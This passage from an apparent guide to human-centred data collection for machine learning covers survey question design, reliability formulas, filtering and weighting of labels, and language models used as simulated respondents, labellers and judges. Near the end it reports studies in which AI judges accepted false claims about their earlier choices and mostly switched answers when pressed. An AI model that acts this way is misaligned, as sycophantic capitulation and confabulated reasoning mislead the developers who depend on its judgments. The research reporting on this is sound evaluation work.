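Developers can prevent some errors before anyone answers, measure others during collection and correct a few afterwards. Prevention matters most for misunderstood questions, because the answers alone rarely show who misread them.

### Testing the questions first

Survey organisations often spend weeks or months revising their questions, according to Eckman and colleagues. They use cognitive interviews, in which a researcher asks a few people to answer a draft question and explain how they understood it. For "How stressed are you?", the researcher might ask "What did you count as stress?" and "What period were you thinking of?" If some people thought of the past minute and others of the whole day, the researcher could add "right now" to the question.

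People can usually explain what they took a word to mean, but they are much less reliable about what influenced their answer. An interviewer therefore learns little by asking whether the order of the options mattered. The developer can test this with a split-ballot pilot instead.

Small pilots detect only large effects. If about half of people answer "yes", a pilot with 50 people per version estimates the difference between versions to within about 20 percentage points, and one with 400 per version to within about 7. A pilot can show that the versions differ, but the developer needs records or other independent evidence to find out which is more accurate.

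The experiments in earlier sections suggest starting with a question like "How many hours of television did you watch yesterday?", followed by an empty box for a number. This format names a definite period, gives no hints about what is normal, and doesn't require people to work out an average for a typical day. However, yesterday may have been unusual, so a developer who wants to know someone's normal viewing has to ask on several days. Shortening the period can also change what a question means, as when people report milder anger for the past week than for the past year.

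Eckman and colleagues recommend putting definitions in the question itself, because respondents often ignore links and pop-up text. Examples can remind people of things they would have forgotten, but if all the examples are common, people tend to leave out less common things. Users of an app that asks about "exercise, such as running or cycling" may therefore not report an afternoon of digging. These recommendations come from survey research, and Eckman and colleagues knew of no research on whether clearer wording also improves labelling tasks.

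### Order, records and repeated questions

If the order of the questions might matter, the developer can randomise it. This stops a single order from influencing everyone in the same way, although, as Eckman and colleagues point out, it doesn't remove order effects. In the 1979 abortion experiment, support for abortion for a woman who wanted no more children was 60.7% with one order and 48.1% with the other. With a random order, about 54.4% would have said yes. This would have replaced a systematic error with a random one, but made individual labels less reliable.

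Randomising the order is more useful if the developer records which order each person saw, because they can then measure the effect of order. Randomising is incompatible with active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the next item to label based on what would help the model most.

Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, also recommend documenting the instructions and response options, and recording how long each answer took and whether people revised it. For phone prompts, the developer should save the times of both the prompt and the answer. Someone who answers a 3 p.m. prompt at 5 p.m. may be describing either moment, and the developer needs both times to choose the right sensor data.

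Response times can help identify people who answer without thinking. In surveys, asking people who answered too fast to slow down worked and did not make them quit early. But a fast answer may also come from practice, so speed alone is a poor reason to delete a label. Researchers can test attention more directly with an item such as "Choose yellow below". Labelling projects often also include items with known answers, but this is impossible for a question about stress. Detailed records also raise privacy concerns.

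Labellers can sometimes identify difficult cases themselves. In one project Eckman and colleagues describe, workers could mark a label as uncertain. They did so more often for some kinds of text, and the trained model also had trouble with those texts. In another experiment, fewer than 3% of labellers chose "don't know", and offering the option did not change the overall distribution of labels. In both cases people were labelling something other than themselves, and people may use such options differently when they describe themselves.

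To measure random error, the developer has to ask some questions again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items in a later session to look for non-attitudes, and varying the wording to look for preferences that people construct on the spot. They suggest that even a small repeated subset would help, but don't say how small. If people repeat their answers 80% of the time, the developer can estimate that rate to within about 8 percentage points with 100 repeated questions, and to within about 4 with 400, provided a different person answers each one. The developer should choose the repeated questions and people at random, since repeating only the questions with suspicious answers would exaggerate the error.

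### Averaging several questions

Asking several questions about the same thing reduces random error. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula for the effect in 1910. If one question has reliability R, the average of k comparable questions has reliability

Rₖ = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

If one question has a reliability of 0.60, the average of three such questions has a reliability of 3 × 0.60 / (1 + 2 × 0.60) = 1.80 / 2.20, or 0.82. To see why, suppose the answers to one question have a variance of 1, with 0.60 from true differences and 0.40 from random error. Averaging three answers keeps the variance from true differences at 0.60 but divides the error variance by three, to 0.133. The reliability is then 0.60 / 0.733, or 0.82.

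The table also shows the correlation that a perfect model would have with the averaged answers, which is the square root of the reliability.

| Questions averaged | Reliability | Highest correlation for a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few extra questions. A long questionnaire may undo some of it, because people get tired and start repeating the same response.

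The formula assumes that all the questions measure the same thing equally well and that their errors are independent. Averaging does not reduce an error that the questions share, such as when someone always leaves out the television they watch on their phone.

An error shared across questions is harder to notice when it differs between people. Suppose that half of the error variance above, 0.20, comes from a habit of choosing high or low numbers, which affects every question equally. The average of three answers then has a variance of 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.20 / 3 = 0.867, and only 69% of it comes from true differences. But the developer sees a correlation of 0.80 between any two questions, takes that as the reliability of each, and calculates a reliability of 0.92 for the average instead of 0.69.

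On a fixed budget, asking each person more questions also means asking fewer people. Suppose a developer can pay for 300 answers to estimate a group's average stress. If each answer has a reliability of 0.60, asking 300 people one question each gives an estimate with less than half the sampling variance of asking 100 people three questions each, because answers vary between people as well as within each person. Asking more people is often better for training data. Asking each person several questions is more useful for test data, where random error in each label limits the score a good model can reach.

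### Weighting and filtering

After collection, a developer might remove people who answer inconsistently or give their answers less weight. A few repeated questions aren't enough to measure each person's consistency well. Someone who repeats their answers 80% of the time has a 26% chance of matching on three or fewer of five repeated questions. If everyone were this consistent, a developer who removed people with three or fewer matches would discard about a quarter of them by chance.

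Filtering can also change whom the data represent. Students whose moods vary a lot may look inconsistent, but they may be the people it is most important for a stress app to serve. In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters also gave lower harm ratings, although part of that link may come from how the researchers measured consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the inconsistency, so developers can't easily avoid the problem by recruiting different people. Filtering also doesn't remove people who give the same wrong answer every time.

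Weighting can also correct for some types of people being underrepresented among those who answered. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter describe a simulation in which a representative dataset contains six labels per tweet from each of two types of people. If only three labels from the second type are available, they copy those three so that both types count equally. This requires knowing the right balance, and assumes that the people who answered resemble the missing people of the same type. The copies add no new information, so the corrected dataset is less precise than its size suggests.

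The same idea could in principle correct for skipped prompts. In the earlier example, the student gave 12 stressed answers and 56 calm ones. Dividing each count by her response rate in that state gives 12 / 0.4 = 30 stressed and 56 / 0.8 = 70 calm, which recovers the true figure of 30% stressed. But to calculate those response rates, the developer would have to know whether she was stressed at the prompts she skipped.

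### Second answers or new items

A recommender system can collect a second rating of a film the user has already rated, or a rating of a new film. Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues compared the two in *Rate It Again* (2009). They report that cleaning a dataset with repeated ratings made recommendations significantly more accurate, and that a repeated rating can "in some circumstances" help more than a new one.

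*Denoising explicit feedback for recommender systems*, a patent application by Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2011), describes a method for cleaning up film ratings when users have rated the same film twice. If the two ratings are the same, the system keeps that rating. If they differ by up to a set threshold, it keeps the one closer to the middle of the scale. If they differ by more, it deletes the rating. With a threshold of one star, the system would turn ratings of 4 and 5 into a 4 and discard ratings of 2 and 5.

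The inventors prefer the milder rating because it influences recommendations less and so does less harm if it is wrong. They report that this worked well in tests, but it biases ratings towards the middle. Suppose a user's true opinion of a film is five stars, and she gives it five stars 80% of the time and four stars otherwise. The system keeps a 5 only if she gives it twice, which happens 64% of the time, so asking again makes her label less accurate. Averaging the two ratings, which the application mentions as an alternative, would reduce the error.

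Because users are unlikely to want to rate everything twice, Amatriain and colleagues suggest rechecking ratings at the ends of the scale, starting with the least consistent users. Ratings in the middle are less stable, but rechecking extreme ones produced larger gains in their study. They suggest this is because extreme ratings have more influence on recommendations and the usual error measure gives large mistakes extra weight.

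These results don't give a general rule for how many new ratings a repeated one is worth. Re-rating also works better for films than for feelings. A user's opinion of a film may hardly change in a month, but a student who answers the same stress question an hour later is reporting on a different moment.

### Modelling people and questionnaires

If a dataset combines several versions of a question, a developer can include the version in the model:

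answer = true value + person's habit + effect of the version + random error

Randomly assigning people to versions of a question lets researchers estimate how much the version changes answers. If a random half of users average 3.4 on one stress scale and the other half average 3.9 on another, the second scale raises answers by about 0.5 relative to the first. Subtracting 0.5 from the second set makes the two sets comparable on average, but doesn't show which scale is closer to the truth. The correction can also be wrong for individuals if the scale affects some people more than others, as the television scales did. If people chose their own version, or if the company changed the scale for everyone in March, the 0.5 could instead reflect a difference between people or seasons.

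Separating a person's rating habits from their true level is harder. The decomposition of labelling error described earlier works because several people judge the same item. Survey researchers can imitate this with anchoring vignettes, which Gary King and colleagues proposed in 2004. Everyone rates the same short description, such as a student with two deadlines and a sick parent, on the scale they use for themselves. Someone who rates the student's stress unusually low may also rate their own stress low. The method relies on people picturing the same situation from the description and applying the scale to others as they do to themselves.

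### Predicting the spread of answers

Another option is to train a model to predict the probability of each answer. Suppose half the students with certain sensor readings answer 1 and the other half answer 5. A model that minimises squared error predicts 3, which none of them chose. A model that predicts the distribution gives 1 and 5 a probability of 50% each. The developer can train this second model with the same loss as a reward model.

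Learning these probabilities requires many answers from similar cases, and repeated answers from the same people to distinguish two kinds of student from one kind whose answers vary. Even then, the predicted spread combines real differences with random error, and the model will reproduce any bias that the answers share. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly object that methods that try to represent everyone's preferences still assume that each answer expresses a preference. If people rate a greeting more or less at random, the random variation in a model of the distribution may be mistaken for differences of opinion.

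### Checking some of the labels

When records exist, the developer can check a random subsample and use the results to correct the rest. For a yes/no question, let s be the share of people with a condition who report it, and f the share of people without it who report it anyway. Then

true share = (reported share − f) / (s − f)

Suppose 12% of 10,000 app users report a diagnosed sleep disorder. The developer checks the medical records of 500 of them and finds that 60% of people with a diagnosis reported it (s), as did 2% of people without one (f). The true share is then (0.12 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02), or 17.2%. It follows that 86% of people who said "yes" have a diagnosis, as do 8% of those who said "no". The developer can train the model on these probabilities instead of treating every answer as certain.

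The correction is imprecise because only about 86 of the 500 people in the check would have a diagnosis. The 60% could easily be off by 10 percentage points, which would put the corrected share anywhere from 15% to 21%. The correction could also be biased if people who let the developer see their records report more honestly than others.

Error rates may also differ between groups. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Jens Ludwig and others that labels with 95% accuracy can still bias a study if the errors are related to what it examines. Suppose 20% of both men and women have a condition, and the only errors are that half of the men who have it deny it. With equal numbers of men and women, 95% of the labels are correct, but the condition appears twice as common in women. The developer would have to check enough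 men and enough women to correct each group separately.

Reports of feelings and opinions can't be checked against a record. A developer could use momentary stress ratings from a subsample to correct weekly ones, but any errors in the momentary ratings would carry over into the corrected labels.

### Asking a language model instead

Language models can produce survey answers faster and more cheaply than people. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in the American National Election Study and found correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 between simulated and human answers. But a language model cannot observe how a person feels. It can predict that a student with an exam tomorrow is probably stressed, but if she is calm, her background won't show it. A stress detector trained on such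 predictions would learn to identify people the language model predicts are stressed, whether or not they are.

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested how well three language models predict individual survey answers. They gave the models information from before 2023 about 500 members of a Dutch panel that surveys the same people repeatedly, then compared the predictions with those people's later answers. On the panel's regular questions, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers when it knew nothing about the person, and 53.1% when it had the person's background, a summary of their earlier answers and the most relevant of those answers. The best result for any model was 53.6%.

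The personal information improved predictions of the overall distribution of answers more than predictions of individuals' answers. It did little to reproduce the groups of similar people that the researchers found in the human answers. On a measure where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means agreement no better than chance, most versions scored about 0 and the best scored 0.133. Predictions were worst for subjective questions, rare answers and topics that depend on lived experience or self-assessment, the cases where a developer most needs to ask the person.

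A 53.6% match rate between simulated and real answers would be less disappointing if people often changed their own answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites research that compares the match rate with how consistently the real people repeat their answers after two weeks, which is a fairer standard than 100%. A high match rate can also be uninformative if most people give the same answer.

### Small choices that change simulated answers

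The results also depend on how researchers set up the simulation. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one about whether the world is just and one about their feelings towards black and white Americans. He varied the language model, its randomness or reasoning settings, the personal information in the prompt, and whether the model answered the questions together or separately, which gave 252 combinations.

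None of them ranked people well. The correlation between simulated and real scores ranged from −0.24 to 0.40 on one questionnaire and from −0.29 to 0.22 on the other. Real scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26, but the correlation between simulated scores ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. With one version of GPT-3.5, raising only the randomness setting from 1 to 1.5 changed the correlation from 0.24 to −0.18.

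Some of this reflects the small human sample. When Cummins split the 85 people in half and used one half to predict the correlation in the other, the typical error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the simulations. However, the seven simulations that most often predicted better than the human data used little or no information about the people they were supposed to represent, so their accuracy did not come from knowledge of those people.

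A developer might try many set-ups and keep the one that best matches some human data. Cummins chose the best set-up on half of the 85 people. Its error was 0.003 on that half but 0.381 on the other. The approach worked better with 500 people from an election survey, where he measured how closely the simulated relationships between answers matched the real ones. The best set-up had a correlation of 0.88 with the human pattern in one half and 0.80 in the other. Across all set-ups that produced usable data, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so someone choosing without human data could have picked a much worse set-up.

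### Language models that label objects

Language models are better suited to producing object labels, because their input includes the tweet to be labelled. But the design of the task affects their labels too. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label the 3,000 tweets from the earlier experiment that used five versions of a labelling task. The 12 task designs in the new study varied whether the model labelled hate speech and offensive language together, whether it received one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. Each model labelled every tweet three times with each design.

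When a model repeated the same prompt design, its labels had a median kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.91. The median fell to 0.76 when the design changed, and agreement with the majority of human labellers was only 0.54. Getting the same labels from a repeated prompt is therefore weak evidence that another reasonable prompt would produce them.

The design also changed how many tweets received each label. The table shows the standard deviation of that percentage across designs, in percentage points.

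| Label | People, five versions | Language models, six designs without confidence | Language models, all 12 designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 3.3 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Hate speech | 2.7 | 5.1 | 5.7 |

The middle column gives the fairer comparison, because nobody asked the human labellers for their confidence. In that column, the models' results varied 1.4 times as much as people's for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech. The versions given to people and models still differed in other ways, so these ratios are rough.

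A design's effect on people does not reliably predict its effect on a model. Judging both labels together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 percentage points, but raised the share that language models called offensive by 2.7 points. The choice of model mattered even more for hate speech, a label that GPT-5.4 applied to 18.6% of the tweets and GPT-4o-mini to 39.8%.

Asking the models how confident they were did not solve the problem. Their stated confidence matched the consistency of their own answers better than it matched their agreement with people, and asking for it raised the share of "offensive" labels by 2.3 percentage points. Reiter and colleagues did not train classifiers on the labels, so the effect on a trained model is unknown.

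### Language models that judge AI answers

Developers also use language models to choose between AI answers. Wu tested fifteen of these models with a version of his swapped-answer experiment. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices. Wu then told the model it had preferred the other answer and asked what made that answer stronger. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

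This looks much better than the human result, but the models could read their first answer in the conversation, whereas people had to remember theirs. When Wu had the models state their choice without giving reasons, the rate at which DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also did significantly worse, though six still rejected nearly all the false statements.

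In another condition, Wu correctly stated which reply the model had chosen but pressed it to change its choice. Among the thirteen models he could test fairly, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. Neither condition resembles ordinary labelling, where the developer records the first choice without following up, but they suggest that a developer should not treat a model's agreement in a follow-up conversation as confirmation of its choice. A better check would be to present the same pair in a new conversation with the replies in reverse order.

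### Using simulated answers alongside real ones

Jia and colleagues think simulated respondents are most useful for designing surveys and testing early drafts. Researchers might use a language model to find an ambiguous term or a missing option before any person sees the question. A language model is less suitable as a replacement for a split-ballot pilot. Cummins cites a study in which researchers slightly reworded moral scenarios in ways that changed their meaning. People's ratings changed accordingly, but language models' ratings stayed nearly the same.

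Simulated answers can also make estimates from a human sample more precise. Suppose a language model predicts an average stress of 4.0 for 10,000 users. A random 500 of them answer the question themselves and average 4.6, while the model's predictions for those 500 average 4.1. The developer can add the gap of 0.5 to the overall prediction and estimate an average of 4.5 for all users. This corrects for bias in the predictions because the 500 are a random sample, and if the predictions are fairly accurate, the estimate is more precise than one based on the 500 answers alone. Adding 0.5 to each of the other 9,500 predictions would not make them equivalent to self-reports, because it corrects the average but not the errors for individual users.
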